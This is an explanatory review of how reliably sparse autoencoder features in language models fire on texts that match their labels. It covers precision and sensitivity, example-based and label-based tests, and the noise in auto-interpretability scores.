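# How reliably sparse autoencoder features fire on texts that match their labels

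## What a feature label claims and how it can be wrong

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to make that activity readable. At each layer, the model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers, and single numbers rarely mean anything on their own. The SAE rewrites the list as a sum of a few "features" from a very large set. Many features are active on recognisable kinds of text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found one in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet for references to the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model usually writes a short label for each feature, and people who use the SAE rely mostly on the labels because nobody can inspect a million features by hand.

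People can use a feature's label to draw conclusions about a text both when the feature is active and when it is inactive. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use the example of a feature for harmful requests. If the feature is active, people conclude that the text contains a harmful request, and if it is inactive, they are tempted to conclude that the text contains none. The usual ways of writing and checking labels give decent evidence for the first conclusion but very little for the second, which depends on how often the feature fires on new texts that fit its label.

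### From activity to features

In the basic design, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, set it out, an encoder turns the model's activity $x$ into feature activations $h$, and a decoder turns $h$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Here $W_E$ and $W_D$ are matrices of learned weights, $b_E$ and $b_D$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of $h$ is one feature. The feature fires at a token when its entry there is above zero, and for whole texts the simplest convention is that one firing token is enough. Nothing in the formulas refers to meaning. Training minimises

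$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the activations, multiplied by a penalty weight $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction coarser. If $\lambda$ is too low, the reconstruction is close but uses so many features that it is hard to read. The penalty applies whenever a feature fires, even where a human reader would want it to, so training pushes a feature toward not firing wherever other features can reconstruct the input nearly as well.

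An SAE's width is the number of features it has, and its L0 is the average number of features active per token. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with widths of about 1, 4 and 34 million, all with an L0 below 300. Good reconstruction at low L0 does not guarantee useful features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct every input perfectly without explaining anything.

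SAE designs differ in how they decide which features are active. In a ReLU SAE, a feature fires whenever its encoder score is above zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* highest-scoring features at each token, then sets any of those without a positive score to zero (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*). A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature.

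### How a feature gets its label

SAEBench uses a typical labelling procedure. It first searches about two million tokens of text, in sequences of 128 tokens, for places where the feature fires. It then selects the sequences with the strongest activations, plus some others sampled with probability proportional to activation, and marks the tokens on which the feature fired. A language model reads these marked examples and writes a description. A language model judge then receives the description and a shuffled set of other texts, and predicts which of them make the feature fire. The auto-interpretability score is the share of correct predictions.

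The label-writing model is shown only texts on which the feature fired, not texts about the same subject on which it did not fire. The label is therefore a guess at what the firings have in common. It is usually worded as a general rule ("possessive 's", "Java exceptions") and doesn't indicate how much of the category the feature covers.

### Precision and sensitivity

Write $F$ for "the feature fires on the text" and $C$ for "the text contains the labelled concept". Then

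$$\text{precision} = P(C \mid F), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(F \mid C)$$

Precision is the share of a feature's firings in which the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues, who call it specificity, had a language model rate the texts on which selected features fired. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of relevant texts on which the feature fires. It is much harder to measure because, instead of just reading the texts on which the feature fired, one needs relevant texts collected without using the feature, and their source matters a good deal.

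Example-based sensitivity uses new texts that resemble the activating examples; Tian and colleagues had a language model write such texts from the examples alone, with no label in between. Label-based sensitivity uses texts that someone generated or selected because they match the label. Paraphrase sensitivity starts from a text on which the feature does fire and rewords it. Huang and colleagues define it for feature $i$ as

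$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:A_i(x)=1}\; \mathbb{P}_{x' \sim \text{Para}(x)}\,[A_i(x') = 1]$$

where $A_i(x) = 1$ means that the feature is active on text $x$, and $\text{Para}(x)$ is the range of paraphrases of $x$. In words: take the texts that activate the feature, and average the chance that a paraphrase activates it too.

A feature can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), whose system *SAGE* tests labels by experiment, report an example from a transcoder (a close relative of the SAE) for the model Qwen3-4b. Neuronpedia, a public database of features, labeled one unit as a detector of English negative contractions with "n't". In tests, the unit responded to "can't" but not at all to sentences with "won't" and "don't". Its label-based sensitivity is therefore poor, but only because the label is wrong. With "can't" in place of "n't" in the label,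 the same unit might pass easily. Its example-based sensitivity could well be high, because a language model that reads a dozen snippets containing "can't" will presumably write more of them. Its paraphrase sensitivity would drop whenever a rewording changed "can't" to "is unable to", even though nothing would be wrong with the unit or the corrected label. Huang and colleagues concede that some rare features may encode exactly the details of wording that a paraphrase changes.

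A label can also be inaccurate because of a fault in the feature. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature that might fire on 95% of tokens that begin with S and miss an arbitrary 5%, because other features fire on those tokens instead. The natural label, "starts with S", would be accurate only if it listed the exceptions.

Often the label and the feature will both be somewhat wrong, with the label slightly too broad and the feature missing some cases it should catch. A label-based test cannot separate these two errors, and Tian and colleagues explain why this problem is worse for SAE features than for neurons. A neuron is part of the model itself, so a miss is evidence against its description, but an SAE feature is a learned approximation, so a miss may be evidence against either the description or the feature.

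### Why a high score can hide low sensitivity

In an invented example, 1,000 out of 1,000,000 texts concern some concept, and a feature labeled with that concept fires on 200 texts.

| | About the concept | Not about it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Feature silent | 810 | 998,990 | 999,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 190/200, or 0.95. Sensitivity is 190/1,000, or 0.19: the feature misses four relevant texts in five.

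Suppose a judge who always recognises the concept is given the label, ten texts on which the feature fires and ten random texts on which it does not. On the firing texts, the judge will be right 95% of the time. On the others, the judge will be wrong only if a text is among the 810 missed, and the chance of that is 810 in 999,800, or less than 0.1%. The expected score is therefore about 97.5%. A feature with the same precision that fired on all 1,000 relevant texts would score only about 0.04 percentage points higher.

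SAEBench uses a different mix of fourteen texts, with ten chosen at random, two with the strongest activations and two drawn in proportion to activation, and scores the judge by plain accuracy. This test has the same blind spot, because if the invented feature is silent on all ten random texts, it would still score about 98.5%. That is slightly higher than before because random texts make up more of the test. The baseline is also higher, since a judge that always answered "silent" would get ten of the fourteen right, or 71%, so a SAEBench score of 0.8 is less impressive than it looks.

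The example depends on the concept being rare. If one text in five contained it, and precision and sensitivity stayed the same, about 17% of the silent texts would be misses and the score on the ten-and-ten test would fall to roughly 89%. The test can therefore partly detect low sensitivity when a concept is common. But wide SAEs are meant largely to pick out uncommon concepts, and for those a random sample of silent texts will almost never include a miss.

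### How much the score depends on the pipeline

A single feature's auto-interpretability score is unreliable even as a measure of what the score can detect. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) took SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one element at a time: the corpus, the random draw of activating texts, the model that writes the label, and the wording of the label. For comparison, they also changed the SAE's architecture, which researchers often use these scores to judge. One of their four metrics, detection, uses ten top-activating and ten random silent texts, the same numbers as in the invented example.

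This is how the variance in detection scores divided among the five sources:

| Source of variation | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 60% | 46% |
| Draw of activating texts | 20% | 17% |
| Model that writes the label | 11% | 9% |
| Wording of the label | 8% | 13% |
| SAE architecture | 1% | 15% |

On the other three metrics, architecture accounted for 3% or less. Part of the corpus effect may be legitimate, since a feature can respond to something common in web text and absent from source code. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of web text.

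A feature's score depends heavily on which texts are drawn. Each draw took ten texts at random from the hundred that activated the feature most strongly. Agreement between draws was measured with the intraclass correlation, the proportion of variance in scores that reflects stable differences between features. Values under 0.5 conventionally count as poor. For detection scores across five draws, the correlation was 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on Apertus-8B. The ten best-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Rewording the label changed scores much less, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.93. One Pythia feature received nearly identical labels on all five draws, but its score on another metric, simulation (the correlation between predicted and actual activations), still ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

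These figures come from one judge model, one layer in each language model and at most 267 features per condition, so the percentages are approximate. Averages over many features can be much steadier than scores for individual features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the SAEBench version with five random seeds on a single SAE of width 65,000. The mean score over 1,000 features was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. This is consistent with noisy individual scores, because the noise cancels over a thousand features and Chanin kept the rest of the pipeline fixed. Van der Ben and colleagues' detection means were also steady, between 0.61 and 0.63 across draws on Pythia-160M, but their simulation means ranged from −0.12 to 0.52, which is hard to reconcile with their general remark that mean scores look stable. An average over many features can describe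 an SAE as a whole, but people read labels one at a time, and the average is weak support for any particular label.

### Four features and their labels

In *Follow the Features*, for example, Swift and Psounis (2026) wanted to pick 100 good examples from a large dataset for instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. They ran the data through the model Gemma 3 12B and an SAE of width 65,000, ranked the features by how strongly and steadily they activated, and chose the examples that expressed the top features most. The top four features were the same for two quite different datasets.

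The selection uses activation statistics and would work the same if no feature had a label. Swift and Psounis see a further advantage in their method, which is that a person could inspect what it selects for and audit or correct it, and the labels matter for this. So they looked up the four features on Neuronpedia. The first was labeled "possessive 's", the second "numbers after quotes", and the fourth "quotation marks followed by numbers", while the third had no label. Only the second had activation records, and these showed it firing on spaces before numbers and on the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's", which doesn't obviously match its label.

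Swift and Psounis call the quality and accessibility of labels a barrier to the human auditing they envisioned. There was no recorded text on which the "possessive 's" feature fired, so anyone checking the label would have had to run the model again to estimate even its precision.

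## Testing features on new texts that resemble their examples

Tian and colleagues built a sensitivity test for features that have recorded activating examples. The test requires only those examples and a language model to write similar texts.

They collected the examples in the same way as Karvonen and colleagues, from 2 million tokens of corpus text, and kept 15 for each feature: the 10 with the strongest activation and 5 drawn at random with weighting by activation. They cut each example to the firing token and the 10 tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, then read the 15 snippets, with the firing tokens marked, and wrote 10 new texts in a single reply, because separate requests produced less varied texts. The feature's sensitivity score is the fraction of the 10 texts on which it fires.

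One feature in their published prompt fires on the word "resource" in writing about software. Its examples include a line of C++ code and a question about the Java equivalent of a JavaScript folder. The new texts include a question about configuring the resource directory of a Python web application and a warning against heavy computation while a program allocates resources. The instructions were to keep what the examples had in common and change only what differed among them.

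GPT-4.1-mini received no labels, so if a feature doesn't fire in this test, a wrong label can't be the reason, as it was for the "n't" unit. GPT-4.1-mini could still have misinterpreted the examples, so a person needs to check the test.

In pilot runs, Tian and colleagues added automatically written labels to the prompt, and the resulting texts were less likely to make the feature fire. After looking at samples, they blamed labels that were too general or imprecise. This observation was informal, but it is a bad sign for labels, because the prompt presumably contained the same examples with or without them.

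### Which features get a score

A feature must pass two filters before it gets a score. It needs at least 15 activating examples in the 2 million tokens, and at least 90% of its shortened examples must still make it fire when the model reads them on their own. A feature with 15 examples can therefore fail on only one. The second filter is needed because cutting a passage to about 21 tokens can remove context that the feature depends on. If a feature doesn't fire on its own shortened examples, its failure to fire on new texts of the same length isn't evidence that it is unreliable.

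### Results for one SAE with a million features

Tian and colleagues looked most closely at one SAE from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a collection released for Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models. It is a JumpReLU SAE with about a million features and an L0 of 107, trained on layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter model. Of 10,000 features sampled at random, 2,061 passed the filters. Most of these scored well, although the scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Average sensitivity in SAEs of this width was between 0.85 and 0.87, somewhat lower than in narrower ones.

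They then compared sensitivity with three other properties of the same features. Its correlation was 0.24 with the auto-interpretability score, −0.06 with frequency (how often the feature fires), and 0.06 with decoder similarity. Each feature contributes its own fixed direction to the SAE's reconstruction, and decoder similarity measures how closely that direction matches the nearest one belonging to another feature. A high value may mean that the two features are entangled.

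Tian and colleagues find the weak correlations encouraging because they suggest that sensitivity captures something the existing measures miss. That seems right for frequency and decoder similarity, but it is less clear for interpretability, because single-feature scores are so noisy. With the intraclass correlations of 0.18 and 0.07 that van der Ben and colleagues found, noise alone would limit the correlation with any other measure to about 0.42 (the square root of 0.18) or 0.26, even if the underlying qualities were perfectly related. Those figures come from other SAEs and a slightly different test, so they don't provide a valid correction for the 0.24. But they do mean that a correlation of 0.24 can't by itself establish that interpretability and sensitivity are separate qualities.

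Some features had a sensitivity of at least 0.8 but an interpretability score of at most 0.6. Tian and colleagues inspected features of this kind, found that most looked interpretable, and concluded that the low scores were mainly noise. They used Karvonen and colleagues' fourteen-text test, on which a score of 0.6 or less means that the judge gave at most eight right answers. A judge that always answered "silent" would get ten right.

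The opposite disagreement matters more to people who rely on labels. Of the 2,061 features, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, which means that the judge got at least 13 of the 14 texts right. A minority of these features did badly on new texts:

| Sensitivity | Features | Share of the 1,347 |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.5 | 82 | 6.1% |
| At most 0.2 | 23 | 1.7% |
| 0 | 8 | 0.6% |

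Tian and colleagues write that "many interpretable features have poor sensitivity". "Many" is fair as a count but too strong as a proportion, since about 94% of the interpretable features fired on more than half of their new texts. The sample was about 1% of the SAE, so the whole SAE should contain roughly 8,000 features that pass both filters and look interpretable but fail to fire on at least half of the texts written to resemble their examples.

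### Whether the failing texts really fit

A low score counts against a feature only if the new texts have whatever the examples have in common. Tian and colleagues had human annotators check whether they did. The annotators saw several activating examples of a feature beside one further text and, without knowing where that text came from, rated it "indistinguishable" from the examples, "closely related", "weakly related" or "unrelated". Of the 102 texts they rated, 62 were generated texts on which the feature had failed to fire, 24 were genuine activating examples, and 16 were texts generated for a different feature. All the features had interpretability scores of at least 0.9.

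The annotators rated 79% of the 62 failing texts "indistinguishable", compared with 83% of the genuine examples, and rated only one failing text "unrelated". They rated the controls as expected, with 96% of the genuine examples at least "closely related" and every text written for another feature "weakly related" or "unrelated".

This is good evidence that most failures were not the generator's fault, although the sample is small. The four-point gap between failing texts and genuine examples has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The annotators were also not independent of the project, since Katherine Tian, one of the three authors, helped to rate the texts, and another, Nathan Hu, ran the study. Blinding protects against deliberate favouritism, but someone who has spent months with the method may recognise GPT-4.1-mini's style.

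Generated texts on which the feature did fire would have been a more useful control. If annotators had rated those no higher than the texts on which it didn't fire, it would be hard to blame the failures on poor imitation. The texts for other features are too easy to reject to settle that question. Features were also selected for high interpretability scores rather than low sensitivity scores, so some of the 62 texts may be isolated misses by features that usually fire. The check therefore supports the method in general more directly than it supports the verdict on the 23 worst features.

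People can also miss what a feature responds to. Two snippets may look alike to an annotator but differ in a detail of wording or punctuation that the feature tracks perfectly. Such a feature would fire reliably on that detail, but no label a person would naturally write could predict when it fires.

A generator that copied its examples would make almost any feature look reliable, so Tian and colleagues checked the high scores by measuring the longest run of tokens that pairs of texts shared. They counted only runs that ended at the firing token, since later tokens can't affect the activation there.

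| Pair of texts | Share 2 or more tokens | Share 5 or more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Two activating examples | 18.0% | 3.7% |
| A generated text and an activating example | 20.8% | 3.1% |
| Two generated texts | 27.9% | 4.3% |

The texts GPT-4.1-mini generated shared short phrases with the examples slightly more often than the examples shared them with one another, and shared long passages slightly less often, so copying does not explain the high scores. The generated texts resemble each other more than the examples do, so ten of them test a feature somewhat more narrowly than ten new texts from a corpus would.

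### How much ten texts reveal about one feature

A score based on ten texts is coarse. If a feature would fire on 90% of all such texts, its score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{10}} \approx 0.095$$

A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.9 could easily score 0.8 or 1.0, so the test can't rank the good features. It is better at finding very bad ones. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.9 has only a 0.16% chance of firing on five or fewer of its ten texts. If all 1,347 interpretable features were that good, about two would have scored 0.5 or below, but 82 did. Some of the 82 may still be middling features that had bad luck, because the chance of scoring that low rises to 3% at a true sensitivity of 0.8 and to 15% at 0.7. It is much safer to conclude that the 23 features at 0.2 or below have low sensitivity, since even a feature that fires half the time would score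 that low only about once in eighteen tests. A feature that scores zero could still have a true sensitivity of up to about 0.26, at the usual 95% confidence level.

These calculations assume that the ten texts are independent, which is too strong an assumption because GPT-4.1-mini wrote them all in one reply. If it misinterpreted the examples, the same error probably affects several of the texts.

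Another source of false failures is a trigger word that comes too early in the text. A feature's activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, and GPT-4.1-mini often put the trigger word near the start. In around 30% of the generated texts, five or fewer tokens came before it, and in 1.5% it was the first token. The feature still fired on most of these texts, but failures were more common when the lead-in was short. Tian and colleagues say that this may account for three of the eight interpretable features that scored zero. The problem probably has little effect on the averages, but it is serious for anyone using a zero as proof that a particular feature is broken. A prompt that asked for longer lead-ins would be an easy improvement.

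### What the score leaves out

Nearly four in five of the sampled features have no score, and the filters did not remove them at random. The first filter removes features with fewer than fifteen examples in 2 million tokens, or about one per 133,000 tokens. A feature for an obscure disease or a little-used programming library could easily miss that threshold, yet capturing such rare features is much of the reason for building an SAE with a million features.

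The sensitivity of the rarest features is unknown. Huang and colleagues found that rare features stop firing on paraphrases far more often than common ones, which suggests that the missing features may be less sensitive. But even the features they call rare were active on more than 0.5% of inputs, and most of the features that failed this filter would be much rarer. Among the features that Tian and colleagues tested, frequency hardly mattered.

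The second filter removes features that need more context than a short snippet provides, such as a feature that responds to a word only after an earlier paragraph has set the topic. Across 112 smaller SAEs, Tian and colleagues report that this filter raised average sensitivity from 0.830 to 0.983. The excluded features must have averaged around 0.55. Some of them may be unreliable, and others may work well on full-length documents. Leaving them out was reasonable because tests on short snippets cannot distinguish the two cases. But the filtered averages describe only features that work on short texts, so they may not apply to a feature picked from an SAE's full list.

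The score also barely depends on activation strength. Any activation above zero counts as a success, even if the feature fired ten times as strongly on its original examples. Someone who uses a feature as an alarm and raises the threshold to avoid false positives would catch fewer texts than the score suggests. The same rule can also make a score too low. In a JumpReLU SAE, a feature that falls just short of its learned threshold on all ten texts gets a zero, just like a feature that doesn't respond to them at all. Huang and colleagues found that near misses of this kind explain many of the dropouts in TopK SAEs.

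### A perfect label, "but nothing broader"

Tian and colleagues describe their score as the sensitivity a feature would have if people had a perfect explanation of it, one precise enough to produce indistinguishable examples "but nothing broader". Real labels are often broader, so even an accurate score can greatly overstate how often the feature fires on texts that fit its label.

Suppose that every text resembling a feature's examples also fits its label, and that such texts make up a share $q$ of all the texts that fit. Label-based sensitivity is then a weighted average:

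$$P(F \mid C) = q\, s_{\text{near}} + (1 - q)\, s_{\text{far}}$$

Among texts that fit the label, the feature's sensitivity is $s_{\text{near}}$ on those that resemble its examples and $s_{\text{far}}$ on the rest. The example-based test estimates only $s_{\text{near}}$.

A hypothetical feature is labeled "harmful requests", but nearly all its examples are requests for help with weapons. GPT-4.1-mini would write more requests about weapons, and the feature might fire on 90% of them. If such requests are a fifth of all harmful requests, and the feature fires on 5% of the others, its sensitivity to harmful requests in general is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.22. Both numbers are correct, but the 0.9 would badly mislead anyone who needed the 0.22 because they assumed a text was harmless whenever the feature didn't fire.

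The choice of examples may widen the gap. Ten of the fifteen examples are the feature's strongest activations, and the prompt specified texts that would activate it strongly. For a feature that fires often, the new texts will therefore tend to resemble its clearest cases. Borderline cases, where misses are probably more common, are tested less.

The test could miss some gaps in a feature's coverage. Tian and colleagues mention a "math" feature that fails to fire on algebra because a more specific algebra feature fires instead. Such a feature's examples would contain little or no algebra, and a model instructed to avoid new types of variation would be unlikely to write any. The feature could therefore score 1.0 without firing on any algebra problem in the corpus.

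## Testing features on texts chosen or written from their labels

A test that starts from the label can reveal failures that Tian and colleagues' test leaves out, such as the "math" feature not firing on algebra. But a feature may fail such a test because its label is inaccurate.

### Searching ordinary text for a concept

In July 2024, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson of Anthropic tested the features that Templeton and colleagues had highlighted in Claude 3 Sonnet, using texts chosen or written from the features' labels. Their note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) is early work on an old model, and Anthropic asked readers to treat it like preliminary results that a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

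The researchers searched existing text instead of generating new text, so a language model only had to recognise a concept, not produce every form it takes in realistic proportions. For each of four concepts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rated the concept's relevance to each snippet from 0 to 10. The researchers ran the snippets through Claude 3 Sonnet inside 2,048-token passages, so missing context can't explain the failures. A feature passed if it fired anywhere in the snippet.

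The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare to study. The other three features, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions, usually did not fire even on snippets that Claude rated highly relevant. One such snippet is about how axons, the long fibres of nerve cells, do not grow through scar tissue, and about proteins that may inhibit them. Claude gave it 10 out of 10 for neuroscience and research on brains or minds, but the "brain sciences" feature did not fire on any of its tokens. The tourist attractions feature also did not fire on a passage about Angkor Wat.

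People who spot-checked Claude's ratings agreed with them, so poor judging is an unlikely explanation. An overly broad label is a more likely one. The axon snippet is clearly about neuroscience, but it never uses the word "brain", and a narrower label might have excluded it.

The researchers also counted how many of the snippets rated 9 or 10 activated each of the other features in the SAE. The highlighted features ranked in the top 0.1% to 10%, well behind the top-ranked features. A feature for the history of tourist attractions fired on all of these tourist snippets. The top-ranked feature for brain sciences seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, whether or not they concerned the brain, and the researchers could not interpret the top-ranked feature for transit. A feature can be sensitive without being precise, since one that fired on every text would have a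 sensitivity of 1.

The researchers suggested that a "family" of features may share a broad concept, with each feature covering part of it. They found a feature that fired very close to the word "brain", often where the highlighted feature did not fire. Different types of snippet also activated different groups of features. Families could be the whole explanation only if every clear instance of a concept activated some interpretable set of features, and the researchers could not show that it did. They left open the possibility that the SAE had failed to capture part of what the model represented.

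### Writing texts from the label

Han and colleagues had a language model write sentences from a label alone and counted how many activated the feature. To pass, a sentence had to activate the feature more than half as strongly as the strongest of its top ten known examples. They tested ten randomly chosen features in each of four layers of three models, first with labels that GPT-5 wrote by Neuronpedia's method and then with labels from SAGE. This table gives the share of sentences that passed, with Neuronpedia-style labels first and SAGE labels second:

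| Layer | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% → 59% | 22% → 54% | 75% → 97% |
| 7 | 57% → 77% | 25% → 54% | 30% → 80% |
| 11 | 30% → 52% | 12% → 23% | 36% → 56% |
| 23 | 12% → 67% | 9% → 28% | 28% → 56% |

The averages over the twelve layers are 30% and 59%. With ten features per layer, a single feature going from complete failure to complete success changes a layer's figure by ten points, so the differences between layers are not very informative. But the improvement appears in all twelve layers.

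SAGE starts with several hypotheses about what activates a feature. It writes a test text for each, measures the activation, and then accepts, rejects or revises the hypothesis. The "n't" label failed this test, and the revised label covered only "can't". A label for mentions of Java exceptions was narrowed to the string "IllegalArgument".

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, ran a larger test with 300 features in each of six layers and ten sentences per label. They also required activation to reach half the maximum recorded on Neuronpedia. They trained a model to write their own labels. During training, they generated texts from several candidate labels for a feature and rewarded the label whose texts activated the feature most strongly. In a separate test of 50 features, three people used the labels to decide which of two similar texts activated each feature.

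| Source of the label | Sentences that passed, by layer | Average | Correct human choices out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (Neuronpedia's default) | 16–38% | 27% | 31.0 |
| GPT-5 | 19–54% | 41% | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19–56% | 43% | 40.7 |
| SAEExplainer | 27–58% | 49% | 43.7 |

Guessing would give 25 correct choices, so the default labels were only a little better than no label. One default label described a feature as responding to coding syntax and web development. Sentences written from that label didn't activate the feature, because it responded to the programming language Dart. Stronger models make such errors too. GPT-5 described another feature as detecting present-tense verbs that end in "-s", but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

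The pass rate rewards narrow labels. A label that named one reliable trigger phrase would score close to 100% even if the feature also fired on many other things. He and colleagues saw signs of this in their training. When they let the model choose among more candidate labels, the pass rate rose, but the labels matched the feature's effect on the model's output less well. They attributed this to the labels' narrower meaning. The human test offers some reassurance, because a label that was much too narrow would often have failed to fit the genuine activating text.

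Making a label more accurate also doesn't change the feature. Someone who chose the "n't" unit to detect negative contractions still has a detector of "can't", though they can find this out from the more accurate label.

### A label that is close but too broad

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature for the expression "under someone's belt", as in having ten years' experience under one's belt. Its label was "belt". The label fits the texts on which the feature fires, because they all contain that word. But a language model that writes sentences from the label will write about trouser belts and seat belts, and the feature will not fire on those sentences.

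FADE measures these two situations separately. "Clarity" compares activations on texts written from the label with activations on random natural texts. It is 1 if the feature separates the two groups perfectly and 0 if it doesn't separate them at all. "Responsiveness" makes the same comparison between natural texts that a language model judged to contain the concept and those it judged to lack it. "Purity" is the average precision on those natural texts, and it falls if unrelated texts also activate the feature strongly. The "belt" feature has low clarity but high responsiveness and purity.

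Puri and colleagues compared 1,000 SAE features with 1,000 ordinary neurons from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, and wrote labels for both by the same method:

| | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Responsiveness | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Purity | 0.61 | 0.69 |

SAE features did worse than neurons when the test texts came from the label, even though they are supposed to be easier to interpret and the last two rows support this. Puri and colleagues traced the result to a cluster of features like the "belt" one, whose labels were roughly right but too imprecise to produce activating texts. When a feature has a narrow meaning, a brief label can easily leave out the detail that matters.

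Responsiveness isn't an estimate of sensitivity, because Puri and colleagues sampled the natural texts by how strongly they activated the feature and included many of the strongest. The sample therefore provides little evidence of how often the feature misses its concept in ordinary text.

Better labels helped here as well. Neuronpedia's labels for the same SAE had a clarity of 0.43, while those written by Puri and colleagues had a clarity of 0.57. With their method, clarity was 0.39 when a very small model wrote the labels and 0.61 when GPT-4o did.

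### Whether another feature fires instead

One label can fit many features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) found only 235 different labels among those that researchers had written by hand for 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. 82% of the features shared their label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", was used for 101 features.

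Much of this overlap is harmless, because the 101 features are spread over two models and many layers, and a text with plural nouns could activate one in every layer. The corpus also consists largely of grammatical features, so the 82% may not apply elsewhere. Ten features labeled "she" are more concerning because they all come from a single location, and a text that contains "she" might activate only some of them. Some "plural nouns" features had notes limiting them to algebra or to scientific writing. Such a feature should not fire on the plural nouns in a recipe, but a test that used only the short label would count this as a miss.

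He and colleagues studied machine-written labels, which McCann did not, using 2,000 features from one SAE. They took the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar directions and measured what share of them had labels among the 10% most similar. This share would be about 10% if labels were unrelated to directions. It was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for Claude's, and 3.7% for SAEExplainer's. Features with very different directions therefore often had similar default labels.

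Shared labels do not prove that a sibling feature fires when the labeled one is silent. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, provide a more direct test. They took 500 Neuronpedia labels for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, and GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that expressed each labeled concept. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random matching text than to a random text without the concept, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5. For a feature that is simply on or off,

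$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[P(F \mid C) - P(F \mid \text{not } C)\big]$$

where, as before, $F$ means that the feature fires and $C$ that the text contains the concept.

The labeled features had an average AUROC of 0.695. For on-or-off features, this would mean firing on matching texts 39 percentage points more often than on other texts. For each concept, Wu and colleagues then ignored the labels and searched the whole SAE for the feature that best separated 144 training texts. These features averaged 0.917 on new texts. So the SAE usually contained a feature that separated the texts well, but it was often not the labeled one.

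The size of the gap is less certain. GPT-4o-mini wrote the matching texts, while the Gemma models wrote the ordinary texts without the concept, so a search through thousands of features could pick one that responds partly to GPT-4o-mini's style. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, almost the same as the best features. Wu and colleagues also included harder texts in which GPT-4o-mini used related words in a different sense, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They attribute the poor result for labeled features at least partly to the labels, which tended to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract meanings.

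In related work on image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched SAE features to annotated attributes of birds, such as the colour of their underparts, and found that groups of complementary features captured the attributes better than single features did. For language models, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends inspecting sets of features, in part because a specialised feature can fire in place of a general one. Anyone checking whether a concept is absent from a text would first have to find the relevant set of features, and labels are a poor guide to that set.

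### A concept that appears in different settings

A feature can also track a concept in one kind of text but not in another. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied answerability, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They searched SAEs of width 131,000 for the features that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a dataset of short passages with questions about them. They did not use feature labels.

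On new SQuAD questions, the best features were right about 80% of the time, while a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity, reached about 90%. Outside SQuAD, Heindrich and colleagues report that the same features ranged from almost random to better than the probe. Several did well at detecting undefined variables in equations but badly on yes/no questions about a passage. The probe was also uneven, doing badly on questions about the ages of celebrities and invented people, so poor transfer isn't limited to SAEs.

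When Heindrich and colleagues repeated the search on each dataset separately, they always found a feature with more than 80% accuracy, but often a different one. These features seem to form another family. Combining several features that did well on SQuAD improved the results on SQuAD but did no better elsewhere than the best single feature, presumably because SQuAD contains no evidence about which features will matter for equations or celebrities.

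If someone had labeled the best SQuAD feature "unanswerable question", the label would have passed a check on 1,800 new SQuAD questions but would still have been misleading for yes/no questions. The test was also lenient in that the main results use the feature's score before the SAE applies its activation threshold, so a feature could help to classify a question without firing.

### Why these figures are lower than example-based scores

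Pass rates of 27% and 30% can't be validly compared with the average sensitivity of 0.85 to 0.87 that Tian and colleagues report for SAEs with a million features, because the criteria for success differ. Tian and colleagues count any activation above zero, while Han, He and their colleagues require half the maximum, and a feature may fall short of that on many good examples. A useful control would be to apply the same threshold to a feature's ordinary activating texts, which would show how many failures the threshold causes by itself.

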